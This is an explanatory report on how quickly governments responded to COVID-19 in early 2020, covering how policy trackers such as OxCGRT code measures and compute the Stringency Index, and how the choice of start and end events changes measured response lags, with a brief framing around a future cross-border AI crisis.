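# How long governments took to respond to COVID-19: differences between countries and what they imply for a cross-border AI crisis

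## The first months of 2020 and the question of delay

The coronavirus SARS-CoV-2 causes COVID-19, a respiratory disease that doctors in the Chinese city of Wuhan first noticed in December 2019. By the end of March 2020, the virus had reached nearly every country, and almost every government had restricted daily life by closing schools, banning gatherings, shutting borders or ordering people to stay at home. Some governments acted before they had confirmed a case on their own territory, while others waited for weeks after their first. Researchers have since measured these delays and debated their causes. Their work matters to anyone planning for another emergency that crosses borders, including one that starts with an AI system.

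### From a hospital notice to worldwide restrictions

On 30 December 2019 the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission sent the city's hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin. A Chinese business publication reported on one of them the next morning, and the news spread abroad within hours. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, learned of the outbreak that day separately from an enquiry by Taiwan's disease control centre, a system that scans public sources for signs of outbreaks, and its own office in China, which had seen a city bulletin describing 27 cases. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response reconstructed this sequence in *COVID-19* (2021), a review requested by WHO's member states. By 1 January Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced that they would screen arriving travellers. On 5 January WHO alerted every government.

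In mid-January 2020, it was still unclear whether the disease passed from person to person. According to its own log (WHO, 2020), WHO relayed a preliminary Chinese finding of "no clear evidence" of such transmission on 14 January, and told the press the same day that limited transmission was possible. Thailand had confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January, in a woman who had travelled from Wuhan on 8 January. Chinese health experts confirmed on national television on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people, and the authorities locked Wuhan down on 23 January. The Independent Panel's main report gives 830 cases and 25 deaths at that point, while its companion volume, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), gives 581 and 17, probably because the two counts closed at different hours while the numbers were changing quickly.

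WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split evenly over whether to recommend declaring an international emergency. It met again on 30 January, and WHO's Director-General then declared a "public health emergency of international concern", the organisation's highest level of alert. There were 98 known cases and no deaths in 18 countries outside China at the time. On 4 February the Director-General told member states that they had a "window of opportunity" because there were only 176 cases outside China.

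Most governments missed the chance to act in February 2020, which the Independent Panel called "a lost month". Britain's official inquiry later used the same words, according to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). On 24 February a joint mission of WHO and Chinese experts warned that much of the world was "not yet ready, in mindset and materially" to copy the measures that had slowed the virus in China.

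Italy confirmed its first cases on 31 January, in two Chinese tourists in Rome. Three weeks later, an outbreak surfaced in the Lombard town of Codogno. Italy locked down two hotspots on 23 February (World Economic Forum, 2021). The government decided on 4 March to close all the country's schools, and on 9 March it extended the lockdown to the whole population of about 60 million.

Two days later, on 11 March, WHO began to describe COVID-19 as a pandemic. By then 118,000 cases had been counted in 114 countries, and WHO said it was worried by both the spread and the "alarming levels of inaction". National restrictions soon followed. Britain issued voluntary guidance on 16 March and imposed a mandatory lockdown on 23 March; India ordered its population to stay at home on 24 March. *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker)* (Hale, Angrist and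 colleagues) found that only a handful of countries had strong containment policies in early March, but that these policies were in place worldwide a month later, with most of the change occurring within about two weeks. By 22 March, all 148 countries studied in *The relationship between time to a high COVID-19 response level* (Ma, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) had taken at least one measure. Restrictions worldwide were strictest in mid-April, according to *Assessing the impact of local context and priorities regarding domestic disease outbreaks*.

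### Measures without medicines

Nearly everything governments did in those weeks was a non-pharmaceutical intervention (NPI), the epidemiologists' term for a public measure against an epidemic other than drugs or vaccines. Some NPIs apply to particular people, as when health workers find and isolate the infected, trace their contacts and quarantine anyone who may be carrying the virus. Others apply to everyone, such as closing schools and workplaces, cancelling public events, limiting travel and ordering people to stay at home. All of them slow the spread of a respiratory virus by reducing how often infected people come near others, which works whether or not anyone can treat the disease.

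Targeted measures are far less disruptive, but they work only if health workers can find the infected. In early 2020 they often could not, partly because many countries at first tested only people who had symptoms and had recently travelled from Wuhan, so they missed cases once the virus was spreading locally. Infected people could also pass the virus on before they felt ill, and reviews cited by the Independent Panel estimate that 17% to 20% never developed symptoms. A government that does not know who is infected has to restrict everybody or accept the spread.

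During the first wave, governments had little to use against COVID-19 except non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs), so they mainly had to choose which ones to impose, how strictly and when. WHO and its partners launched a large international trial on 18 March to find out which treatments, if any, worked. WHO published its first draft list of candidate vaccines on 11 April, when most of the world was already under restrictions. Te Puni Kōkiri's *COVID-19 response timeline*, a government chronology, dates New Zealand's approval of the Pfizer vaccine to February 2021, almost a year after the country's first case. The timing of NPIs mattered because infections were multiplying. If infections double every few days, there are several times as many of them when a measure starts a week later.

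### Counting the days

A response lag is the number of days from a chosen start event to a chosen end event in one country. The start event might be the first confirmed case, the first death or an international alarm, and the end event might be the first domestic restriction or a national lockdown. If the end event came before the start event, the lag is negative.

New Zealand's measured lag depends on which start and end events are chosen. The country reported its first case on 28 February 2020 and, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Covid-19 timeline*, went into nationwide lockdown at 11:59 p.m. on 25 March. The lag from first case to lockdown is therefore 26 days. Measured from WHO's emergency declaration on 30 January, it is 55 days. Measured from the first death on 29 March, it is minus 4 days, because the lockdown came first. If the end event is instead the closure of the border to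 most foreigners on 19 March, the lag from the first case is 20 days.

All four figures describe the same government conduct. "New Zealand took 26 days" is therefore meaningful only if the start and end events are named, and a ranking of countries can change when a researcher picks a different pair. The date of even a well-chosen start event can change later. New Zealand's health authorities later identified a case from before 28 February, so the lag would be longer if measured from the first infection ever found than from the first infection the government knew about.

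### One threat and many governments

In early 2020, almost every government faced the same virus within a few weeks, with much of the same information. WHO's alert of 5 January went to all member states, scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence by 11 January, and a testing protocol was available two days later. This makes government response times easier to compare than in most emergencies. A flood or a banking collapse hits one country or a few, at different times and with different force, so it is hard to tell whether a government was slow or had a different problem.

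The Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker (OxCGRT) is an unusually full daily record of government policies in more than 180 countries, beginning on 1 January 2020. Hale and colleagues, who built it, describe 19 policy areas and a team of more than four hundred volunteers, with a second person reviewing every entry. Part of the record is used to calculate the Stringency Index, which scores the strictness of a country's closures from 0 to 100. The project did not launch until 22 March 2020, according to the University of Oxford's *The tool that captured the global response to an unprecedented crisis*, so the volunteers must have reconstructed policies for most of the weeks that matter for delay from government statements and press reports.

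Comparisons between two countries are appealing but can easily mislead, as Singapore and France show. They confirmed their first cases within about a day of each other in January. Singapore banned international travel at around the same time, whereas France began by screening travellers and banned public events only when it had roughly 100 cases. Brookings' *The early days of a global pandemic*, a commentary from the end of March 2020, compared Singapore's 844 confirmed cases with more than 40,000 in France and credited Singapore's early strictness. However, France has about twelve times as many people, so its number of cases per person was only about four times Singapore's. Singapore's daily cases also peaked well after the commentary appeared, 115 days into its response according to Ma and colleagues, who used data up to 1 May. Testing, travel links and the date of the count all affect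 such comparisons. Two countries are too few to separate these effects, but researchers can try with 180.

The responses of 180 countries were not 180 independent experiments. The virus reached countries at different times, so a government whose outbreak came late could watch Italy's first. Governments also watched each other's responses, which makes it harder to say what any one of them would have done alone.

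### Fast and good

A table of response lags doesn't rank governments from best to worst, because a lag is only the time between two dates. It doesn't show whether the measure was the right one, whether people complied, or how much hardship it caused. Thomas Hale, who leads the Oxford project, has said that the tracker does not try to measure whether a response was appropriate or effective.

Countries that responded quickly may have faced larger economic losses. *Trading Health for Wealth* (Cross, Ng and Scuffham, 2020) compared China and the 37 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It measured each country's lag from 1 January 2020 to the first day its Stringency Index rose above zero. Each additional day of lag was associated with an infection rate about 3% higher in June and July. Countries with shorter lags also tended to have larger forecast falls in national output.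 These were OECD forecasts from June 2020 that assumed a second wave, not measured losses. Japan and Australia were conspicuous exceptions to the pattern. Both responded quickly and had the smallest forecast falls of the countries the study examined closely, at about 8%.

Britain had the largest, at 15.4%. It responded promptly if judged by its first measure, which came two days after its first confirmed case. Yet the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), judged the response "too little, too late" and concluded that the lockdown of 23 March should have come a week earlier. Both descriptions are accurate, because a government can take a small first measure quickly and still be slow to take a more important one.

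The inquiry's findings also suggest that governments were not simply trading health against freedom and prosperity. It criticised all four governments of the United Kingdom for not examining closely enough what a lockdown would do to vulnerable people and to children out of school. But it also thought that earlier restrictions might have made the mandatory lockdown shorter, or unnecessary. If that is right, delay was responsible for some of the harm lockdown caused.

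In New Zealand, the complaint is about when restrictions ended, whereas a response lag measures only when they began. The Guardian (2026) reported that a royal commission had judged the country's response one of the best in the world, while acknowledging that the period had left "scars". A minister's statement in Scoop's *COVID-19 Inquiry Released* stressed the commission's finding that restrictions had lasted longer than public health advice recommended.

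Waiting could seem reasonable at the time. The Independent Panel concluded that governments failed to act in February because they did not grasp the threat or know how to respond, and because "wait and see" seemed less disruptive than acting while the consequences were uncertain. The panel acknowledges that it judged with hindsight. A government that closed its schools on 30 January, when 98 cases were known outside China, would have accepted definite disruption to avert a danger that might never have arrived. Some governments, mostly in East and South-East Asia, had learned from earlier outbreaks to accept that trade-off.

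Three questions remain. How large were the differences in delay between countries, for a given start and end event? What explains them? And what do they imply for a cross-border AI crisis, meaning serious harm or danger from an AI system that no country can contain alone? Dated records can largely settle how large the differences were. Explaining them is harder because the possible causes overlap. For example, a country with close travel links to China may also be one where people remember an earlier epidemic. The results apply to AI only by analogy, and the analogy holds only to the extent that the factors that sped up or slowed governments in 2020 would also be present in an AI crisis.

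## How trackers turn policies into a daily score

To measure how long governments took to respond, researchers need the date each one acted, defined the same way in every country. Governments don't publish comparable records of this, so policy trackers code their decrees, press releases and speeches, which use different words for similar measures. OxCGRT also combines some of its codes into a daily score, the Stringency Index, which researchers such as Cross and colleagues have used to decide when a government had responded. The coding rules therefore affect which countries appear to have responded quickly.

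### From announcement to code

Suppose a government announces on Thursday 12 March 2020 that every school and university in the country will close from Monday 16 March. An OxCGRT volunteer later looks up the details on government websites and in news reports. The volunteer records the policy by choosing a code from a fixed list, rather than by summarising their own opinion of it. *Variation in government responses to COVID-19* (Hale, Petherick and colleagues, 2023) contains the full list.

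The volunteer records the announcement as a 3 under "school closing", which has four levels. Level 0 means no measures. Level 1 means the government recommends closing, or schools stay open but run very differently from before the pandemic. Level 2 means it requires some kinds of school to close, such as only high schools, and level 3 means it requires all of them to close. This is an ordinal scale, so level 3 is stricter than level 2, but the steps between levels may not be equally large.

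The volunteer then adds a flag for geographic scope, which is general if the policy covers the whole country and targeted if it covers only some regions. This closure applies nationwide, so the volunteer marks it as general.

Volunteers code a policy from the day it takes effect rather than the day it is announced. If a government announces on Thursday 12 March that schools will close on Monday 16 March, Thursday to Sunday stay at 0 unless an earlier measure was already running. A government that gives parents four days' notice therefore looks slower than one that closes schools overnight, even if both decided at the same time. The start date can still be ambiguous, as with New Zealand's lockdown, which began at 11:59 p.m. on 25 March and could reasonably be entered under 25 or 26 March.

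The volunteer also writes a note explaining the choice and saves an archived link to the source. The entry appears in the public data within about an hour, before anyone else has looked at it. It carries the label "provisional" inside the project's own system. A small team quickly checks for gross errors, such as an accidentally deleted column. Later, a reviewer compares the entry with the original source and either confirms it or refers it to someone else for a decision. Hale and colleagues accepted the risk of publishing unchecked entries because the virus was spreading too fast to wait for review.

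School closures are among the easier policies to code. "Workplace closing" is harder because a volunteer has to decide whether a government has closed everything except essential businesses, and some governments published very long lists of essential businesses. The line between levels 0 and 1 is blurry for most indicators. It often separates "no policy" from a mild recommendation, and Hale and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the volunteer's judgement. That matters for any study that measures response time up to a government's first recorded action, because an action is recorded only when the level rises above 0.

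### From codes to a score

The Stringency Index uses nine indicators. Eight of them cover closure and containment: schools, workplaces, public events, gatherings, public transport, stay-at-home orders, movement within the country and international travel. The ninth covers public information campaigns. Their scales have different lengths, so OxCGRT first converts each code into a sub-index score from 0 to 100:

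I = 100 × (v − 0.5(F − f)) / N

Here, I is the sub-index score for one indicator on one day, v is the code for that day, and N is the highest code the indicator allows. F is 1 if the indicator has a geographic flag and 0 if it doesn't. Of the nine indicators, only international travel has no flag. The flag's value, f, is 1 for a general policy and 0 for a targeted one. If v is 0, the score is 0.

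The middle term subtracts 0.5 from v if the policy is targeted, and nothing otherwise. For the school closure above, v and N are both 3, and F and f are both 1, so the score is 100. If the government had closed the schools in only one region, f would be 0 and the score would be 100 × 2.5 / 3, or 83.3.

The Stringency Index is the plain average of the nine sub-index scores. One indicator at its maximum, with the others at zero, gives an index of 11.1. Hale and colleagues chose this method because it is easy to understand and check. They call the equal weighting a strong assumption and encourage researchers to build their own combinations. Closing all non-essential workplaces counts for no more than running a coordinated information campaign. Within each indicator, going from advice to a partial order adds as much as going from a partial order to a complete one.

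A fuller example shows what this does to a strict lockdown. All the policies in it apply nationwide.

| Indicator | Policy in force | Code (v) | Maximum (N) | Sub-index score (I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | All levels closed | 3 | 3 | 100 |
| Workplaces | All but essential ones closed | 3 | 3 | 100 |
| Public events | Compulsory cancellation | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| Gatherings | Limit of between 11 and 100 people | 3 | 4 | 75 |
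| Public transport | No measures | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Staying at home | Compulsory, except for exercise, shopping and essential trips | 2 | 3 | 66.7 |
| Movement within the country | Restrictions in place | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| International travel | Ban on arrivals from some regions | 3 | 4 | 75 |
| Public information | Coordinated campaign | 2 | 2 | 100 |

The scores add up to 716.7, and dividing by nine gives 79.6. Most people living under these rules would call them a lockdown. But a researcher who defines the end event as an index of 80 would record that this country had not yet responded, because it had not restricted public transport. Suppose the government then cuts bus services heavily in one city. Public transport goes from 0 to a targeted 1, which adds 25 points to that indicator and raises the index to 82.4, although almost nothing has changed for anyone outside that city. Hale and colleagues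 warn against reading much into single-digit movements of the index, but a researcher who uses a fixed threshold can't avoid doing so.

The result also depends on the version of the index. OxCGRT started in March 2020 with seven indicators and added separate ones for gatherings and stay-at-home orders in April. The project still publishes the original seven-part index for continuity. That version counts only the higher of the scores for public events and gatherings, and only the higher of the scores for staying at home and movement within the country. The lockdown in the table scores 82.1 on it, so it passes 80 without any change to the buses.

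Scores in the middle of the range are harder to interpret than those near the top. A government can score 41.7 without putting anyone in the country under an order. It would get that score if it recommended closing schools, workplaces and public transport, cancelling events, staying at home and not travelling between regions. It would also have to screen arriving travellers and run a national information campaign, with no limit on gatherings.

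Hale and colleagues work through a different case in their technical appendix, in which a government has ordered some schools to close nationwide, cancelled public events in part of the country and banned arrivals from some regions. That government scores 43.98, barely two points from the previous case, even though it uses compulsion and the other government relies on advice. The difference is obvious in the separate codes, which are therefore the better source for when a government first used compulsion.

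### Where the score misleads

If OxCGRT has no data for an indicator on a given day, it counts that indicator as zero in the index. Leaving the indicator out and averaging the rest would mean assuming that the missing policy was about as strict as the others. Hale and colleagues chose zero because they didn't want to generalise from little information, and they admit that this "punishes" countries with thinner records. In the lockdown above, losing the data on schools would lower the index from 79.6 to 68.5. A country whose government publishes little online, or whose press is hard to search, could therefore look slower to respond than it was.

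Large countries have the opposite problem. When rules differ between regions, the national code records the strictest one. If the government in the example had imposed its domestic restrictions in a single province, while keeping the travel ban and the information campaign national, the index would be 67.1, because the half-step deductions for targeted policies remove only about 12 points, however small the province is. Our World in Data, which publishes the index as maps and charts, also warns in *What is the COVID-19 Stringency Index?* that a national score describes the strictest sub-region.

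This rule makes the first local outbreak very important when measuring response lags. Italy's lockdown of two hotspots on 23 February 2020 counts towards its national score from that day, more than two weeks before the government extended the lockdown to the whole country. Hale and colleagues argue that the rule suits studies of how policies affect the virus's spread, because strict local measures tend to be where the virus is. They concede that it is less suited to describing a whole country. Where the problem is severe, as in Brazil and the United States, OxCGRT also coded states separately, so researchers can average across them instead. Researchers can also use the flags to count only general policies.

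International travel is an exception to the strictest-region rule. It has no flag, and volunteers generally recorded the level that applied everywhere in the country. A country whose borders were completely closed because of a civil war still gets the maximum code, which is worth 11.1 points on the index. A measure that counts any score above zero as a response would therefore count that country as having responded to the virus, even if its borders closed before its government knew the virus existed.

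The categories are also wide. In spring 2020 Britain and France both had stay-at-home orders coded at level 2, although only people in France had to fill in a form before leaving the house. A night-time curfew is also coded 2, even if people can go wherever they like during the day. The written notes record these details, but the index doesn't use them.

The index also doesn't measure enforcement or compliance. If a government orders workplaces to close and many people go on working, volunteers still record the order. They don't record closures that businesses chose themselves. This is reasonable for studying how long governments took to act, but it is a serious limitation for studying how delay affected infections, because an order reduces infections only if people follow it.

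There is some evidence that the scores correspond to behaviour. Hale and colleagues compared them with Google's records of mobile-phone movements from 15 February to 9 October 2020. Within countries, a higher Stringency Index was associated with more time at home and fewer visits to workplaces, shops and transit stations. They present these associations as merely suggestive, because the comparison can't show whether people stayed at home to comply with the policies or because they were frightened by the same news that prompted their governments to act.

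### How reliable the codes are

By the end of 2020, 84.79% of OxCGRT's data points had never changed, the figure most favourable to the tracker. Hale and colleagues take this as a sign of accurate initial coding. Some changes reflect later revisions to the coding scheme rather than mistakes, so the error rate among checked entries may be lower than the remaining 15% suggests. But an entry can also go unchanged because nobody checked it. Reviewers had examined or altered about 320,000, or roughly 27%, of the 1.2 million data points that volunteers collected between June and December 2020. Of those 320,000, they confirmed only 51% without edits.

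The same article describes a second coder reviewing every data point, but by the final release, according to Hale and colleagues, a second person had reviewed 66% of all data points and 63% of national data points. Reviewers had amended 11% of the national data. In 85 of the 185 countries, they had confirmed fewer than half of the data points.

A tougher test is to have two people code the same policy without seeing each other's work. In OxCGRT's comparisons of this kind, the two coders agreed 66.54% of the time. The project deliberately collected 628 duplicate data points. Another 29,088 came from volunteers mistakenly entering data in a hidden part of the system for regional data, where somebody had usually coded the same thing again in the right place. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from states and provinces, where the coding rules are more complicated, so agreement on national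 policies may well be better. The percentage also counts a one-level disagreement the same as a three-level one.

All of these percentages are also weak evidence of how accurately the volunteers dated policy changes, which is what a researcher measuring response lags needs to know. The percentages count every day, and on most days nothing changes. Suppose two volunteers code a three-month school closure, and one dates its start two days later than the other. They agree on about 98% of the data points, but their response lags differ by two days.

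Hale and colleagues also checked whether their simple average distorts the policy codes. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability from answers to individual questions. They treated the policy codes as the answers and the strictness of the government's response as the ability. The method estimates how much each indicator reveals about strictness, whereas the simple average treats all indicators alike. The item response scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the Stringency Index, where 1 would be a perfect match.

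This is good evidence that equal weighting does little harm to the overall picture. It can't reveal wrong codes, because both scores are calculated from the same codes. If a volunteer enters a closure a week late, both scores change a week late. Two series can also have a correlation of 0.98 and still cross a threshold on different days, as suggested by the lockdown that scores 79.6 on one version of the index and 82.1 on another.

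### Databases of individual policies

OxCGRT records how strict each country's policy was on each date. Other projects record individual policies, each with a description and dates. CoronaNet does this for 195 countries, and the Complexity Science Hub's list of control strategies does it for 56, of which 33 are European. Hale and colleagues compare both with OxCGRT, their own dataset, so they have an interest in the result, though they are fairly generous about what the others do better.

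Lists of individual policies show what a government ordered on a given day in more detail than daily scores do. CoronaNet records whether a measure was compulsory, who enforced it and whether a travel restriction applied to people entering or leaving. It also includes declarations of a state of emergency, which OxCGRT omits. The Complexity Science Hub sorts measures into four levels of increasing detail and includes crisis plans and efforts to secure supplies. COVID AMP distinguishes more than 70 subtypes of policy, according to *Open data for COVID-19 policy analysis and mapping*. Such lists are well suited to measuring response lags that end with a specific act, such as the first declaration of an emergency. They can also distinguish two successive orders that OxCGRT would give the same code.

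Country-days are easier to compare with other daily data, such as cases, deaths or movement. They also capture informal measures that never became separate policies, such as temporary travel limits over a public holiday. Researchers can convert either kind of record into the other, but turning a list of policies into a daily series takes work, and the Complexity Science Hub's list has no scale of strictness. The three trackers also differ in coverage. Only OxCGRT tracks public transport, the one indicator that kept the lockdown's score in the table under 80.

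CoronaNet also produces an index, which Hale and colleagues compared with the Oxford government response index (a broader relative of the Stringency Index). Within each country over time, the two indices had an average correlation of 0.85, so they mostly agree about when a given government was tightening or loosening its rules. The correlation between the indices was only 0.275 when Hale and colleagues compared countries with each other.

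They attribute the gap to the way CoronaNet builds its index. It estimates how willing a government was to impose restrictions relative to what others were doing at the time, so a government that closes its schools after most others have done so gains little. The United States and Nigeria both closed primary schools in March 2020, the United States a few weeks earlier, and its CoronaNet score was a full standard deviation higher. (A standard deviation is a common measure of how widely scores spread around their average.)

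That explanation is plausible. If it is right, CoronaNet's index is a poor way to measure when a government responded, because the score already includes how early it acted. The dates in CoronaNet's underlying list don't have this problem. Still, a correlation of 0.275 is too low to attribute the whole difference to method without checking some countries by hand, and it is a reason to prefer findings about delay that hold up in more than one database.

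### The final dataset

OxCGRT stopped updating its data at the end of 2022 and released a final version in June 2023. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, the Oxford school that ran the project, the dataset has more than 8 million data points and covers 185 countries and 210 states, provinces and cities from 1 January 2020 to 31 December 2022. More than 1,500 volunteers had worked on it by then, up from about 400 at the time of the 2021 article. The dataset has 25 indicators, including one free-text field. The final release has separate versions of the Stringency Index for vaccinated and unvaccinated people, but they are identical for early 2020 because there were no vaccines yet.

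Most early studies of delay used the data as they stood in the spring or summer of 2020, before much of the reviewing and some changes of definition. In November 2020, for instance, the project widened level 1 of the school indicator to include schools that stayed open with major changes, and volunteers edited the earlier entries to match. Repeating a study that dated first responses from that indicator could give different lags for some countries with the final data. Readers can check this because the older files remain public. One of those older collections, the Blavatnik School of Government's *Systematic dataset of USA sub-national Covid-19 policy data*, has a notice recommending it only to people who need historical versions.

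## Starting and stopping the clock

A policy database gives the date when a government's measures reached a certain level. To calculate a response lag, a researcher also needs a start date and a rule for governments that acted before that date or never acted.

For one country, let P(t) be the level of the chosen policy measure on day t, c the threshold that counts as a response, and S the date of the start event. The response lag L is then:

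L = T − S, where T is the first date t on which P(t) ≥ c

P might be the code for school closing, with c = 3, or the Stringency Index, with c = 80. Because T is the first date on which P reaches c, even a brief measure can stop the clock. To avoid this, Summan and Nandi (2021) counted only lockdowns of at least 72 hours, which excluded weekend closures.

Researchers also date policies differently. OxCGRT uses the day a policy takes effect. Stephens, Berengueres and colleagues (2020) collected dates for 87 policies in 17 countries for *Does the timing of government COVID-19 policy interventions matter?*, and used the first announcement when they found no explicit start date. A government that gave a week's notice could look a week faster in their data.

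### Choosing a start event

The table below shows how much the lag depends on the start event. Every lag ends with the first control on movement inside the country, and the dates come from Delatorre, Mir and colleagues (2020), *Tracking the onset date of the community spread of SARS-CoV-2 in western*.

| Country | Days from WHO's emergency declaration (30 January) | Days from first reported case | Days from first recorded death | Days from estimated start of local spread |
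|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 24 | 24 | 2 | 41 |
| Spain | 41 | 40 | 27 | 48 |
| France | 42 | 48 | 26 | 57 |
| Netherlands | 42 | 14 | 6 | 48 |
| Belgium | 43 | 40 | 2 | 44 |
| Germany | 43 | 46 | 4 | 41 |
| Brazil | 43 | 16 | −4 | 40 |
| United Kingdom | 46 | 46 | 11 | 48 |

The Netherlands responded 32 days faster than the United Kingdom when measured from each country's first case. But it introduced controls only four days earlier, on 12 March rather than 16 March. The other 28 days reflect its later first case, on 27 February rather than 30 January. Spain was the slowest of the eight countries when measured from the first death, but the second fastest when measured from WHO's declaration.

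The last column is an estimate. Delatorre and colleagues assumed that deaths follow infections by about 20 days and that about 1% of infected people die. They projected the early growth in deaths back to the day when one person in the country would have been infected. If the virus arrived with ten people instead, the lags outside Italy are seven to nine days shorter, but those for the Netherlands and the United Kingdom still differ by no more than two days. Genetic studies often give later dates for the start of local spread, so these lags may be too long.

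The first confirmed case is the most common start event, and it depends on testing. A country that tests little finds its first case late, so its government seems to respond quickly. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave* (Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2021) simulated the early epidemic using travel and population data. It estimated that by 8 March 2020 health authorities had detected about 9 in every 1,000 infections in the United States and 35 in every 1,000 in Europe. The European figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 90, so detection rates could have differed widely between countries.

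Stored samples also show that testers missed early infections. *Retrospective screening of routine respiratory samples revealed undetected community transmission and missed* describes tests on old specimens from a large British teaching hospital. The virus was already circulating widely in early February but went unnoticed because testing rules were narrow.

Correcting the first-case date afterwards is hard. *Dating first cases of COVID-19* estimates when the virus reached each country by extrapolating from the dates of its earliest reported cases. The median estimate is only 4.2 days before the first verified case, and the largest gap is 24 days. But Delatorre and colleagues' method gives a gap of 34 days for the Netherlands. Extrapolating from reported cases probably works badly where testers missed whole chains of infection.

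Good testing can also start the clock too early. A country may find an infected traveller who passes the virus to nobody, and then have no outbreak for weeks. Its government will look slow partly because its health workers detected that first case.

Starting the clock at a first case found only in hindsight causes a similar problem. Cross and colleagues give China a lag of 49 days from its first local case to its first measure, the longest among the nine countries they examined closely. Its lag from 1 January 2020 was about five days, the shortest of the nine. Together, the two figures imply a first case in mid-November 2019, weeks before doctors in Wuhan noticed the disease.

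Deaths are harder to miss than mild infections, but they come later. Delatorre and colleagues estimate that infections doubled every 2.2 to 2.9 days in the early outbreaks they studied. At a doubling time of 2.5 days, infections grow about 250-fold in the 20 days between an infection and a death. The first death may also come later in a country with a young population, because the disease kills mostly older people. Doctors also missed some deaths. *Positive Retrospective SARS-CoV-2 Testing in a Case of Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* reports a patient in Alabama who died of the disease 26 days before the state's first recognised death.

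Starting the clock at a set number of cases makes it less sensitive to a single traveller. Summan and Nandi found that national school closures came an average of 13 days after the first case, 7 days after the fifth and 6 days after the tenth. But ten cases are a much larger share of the population in Iceland than in India, so some researchers prefer cases per head. One case per million people is about 5 cases in New Zealand, 67 in France and 1,400 in China. A single traveller takes Iceland past that threshold, while a large country can have a serious outbreak in one city and still be below it. The date a country reaches such a threshold still depends on testing, and also on policy, because closing borders early may delay it.

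A common calendar date, such as 1 January or WHO's declaration on 30 January, avoids these problems with testing. But it treats all countries as if the threat reached them at the same time, so a government with no cases in February looks as slow as one that ignored a growing outbreak.

Whether the clock starts on a calendar date or at a country's first case matters a great deal, because the dates of first reported cases varied more than the dates of governments' decisions. *The global viralization of policies to contain the spreading of the COVID-19* (Nazif-Muñoz, Peña and colleagues, 2021) found that countries reported their first case an average of 62 days after 31 December 2019, with a standard deviation of 18 days. They closed schools nationally after an average of 77 days, with a standard deviation of only 7 days. Much of the variation in the lag between first case and school closure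 therefore reflects when countries found the virus.

Measuring a government's lag from its country's first case can make it look as if governments learned to respond faster. Suppose two governments both close their schools on 16 March, one with a first case on 25 January and the other with a first case on 10 March. Their lags are 51 days and 6 days. Stephens and colleagues found that a country's average lag was about half a day shorter for each day later that its first case came, and concluded that countries had become quicker. Some may have, but the same pattern would appear if governments had acted at around the same time.

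### Choosing an end event

Britain's lag in Cross and colleagues' data could be 2 days, 55 days or undefined, depending on which response stops the clock. Britain introduced its first measure 2 days after its first case and reached its highest Stringency Index 55 days after that case. Its highest score was 76, so its lag to an index of 80 is undefined.

The first measure is the easiest threshold to reach. If it includes travel rules and information campaigns, many governments had responded before they had a case. Siedschlag and Yan (2020), in *Containing the COVID-19 Pandemic*, therefore counted only seven kinds of domestic restriction, from school closures to limits on travel within the country. They counted any level above zero, which can be just a recommendation. This end event shows when a government first treated the virus as a domestic problem, which may be before people's lives changed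 much.

The event that stops the clock can include advice, even when its name suggests an order. *Investigation of the Importance of Climatic Factors in COVID-19 Worldwide Intensity* (Tzampoglou and Loukidis, 2020) measures delays in issuing "stay-at-home" orders, but its definition includes a recommendation not to leave the house.

National school closures are easier to identify and compare, but they are a less useful measure in countries where regions run the schools. Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues classify Australia, Russia, the Seychelles and the United States as not having closed schools nationally by 1 June, because these countries closed schools region by region. France closed some schools on 7 March and the rest on 16 March, and the study uses the later date. School closure is also only one policy, and a government that closed schools late may have been relying on testing and contact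 tracing.

An index above 80 requires strict measures in several areas at once, which is closer to what most people would call a lockdown. Ma and colleagues found that countries took an average of 26 days from their first case to pass this level. When they counted from each government's first measure instead, countries that first acted before 13 January took an average of 85 days, compared with 13 days for those that first acted after 11 March. On this measure, a government that took a small step in early January looks slow even if it locked down on the same day as everyone else.

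Results from a fixed threshold also depend on the version of the index. Ma and colleagues, who used data from May 2020, describe Britain as reaching a high level late, while Cross and colleagues, who used data from July 2020, show it peaking at 76. Revisions to the index between those dates probably explain the difference.

Siedschlag and Yan avoid a fixed threshold by using the day each country reached its own maximum on OxCGRT's broader government response index. Some countries peaked at around 60 and others at nearly 100. Every country has a maximum, so none drops out for being too lenient. However, this measure can make less ambitious governments look faster, because a government that never plans to go beyond 60 has less far to go. In Cross and colleagues' data, Sweden reached its highest Stringency Index 26 days after its first measure, half the time Britain took, but Sweden's maximum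 was 46. Nobody could have identified these dates at the time either, because stricter measures might still have followed.

### Governments that acted early or never acted

Four of the nine countries that Cross and colleagues examined closely have negative lags from first case to first measure: Colombia (−46 days), Norway (−27), Japan (−8) and Finland (−3). The other five have lags of 0 (Australia), 2 (Britain), 12 (the United States), 37 (Sweden) and 49 (China). The average depends on what a researcher does with the negative numbers:

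| Treatment of negative lags | Countries left | Average lag in days |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 9 | 1.8 |
| Set them to zero | 9 | 11.1 |
| Drop them | 5 | 20.0 |
| Drop them and the zero | 4 | 25.0 |

Researchers have handled negative lags in several of these ways. Stephens and colleagues kept them, as did Tzampoglou and Loukidis. Summan and Nandi set them to zero, so a government that closed its borders a month before its first case counts the same as one that closed them on the day of that case. Siedschlag and Yan used a model that accepts only positive waiting times, and their analysis of first domestic restrictions covers at most 90 of their 124 countries.

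Dropping negative lags removes the fastest governments, which raises the average. If experience of an earlier epidemic helped some governments act before their first case, a study that excludes them will probably also underestimate how much experience mattered. The excluded countries may be unusual in other ways too. Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues list 14 countries that closed their schools before reporting a case, including Laos, Malawi, Myanmar, Syria and Yemen. Their analysis covers 143 countries when the clock starts on a calendar date, but 128 when it starts at the first case.

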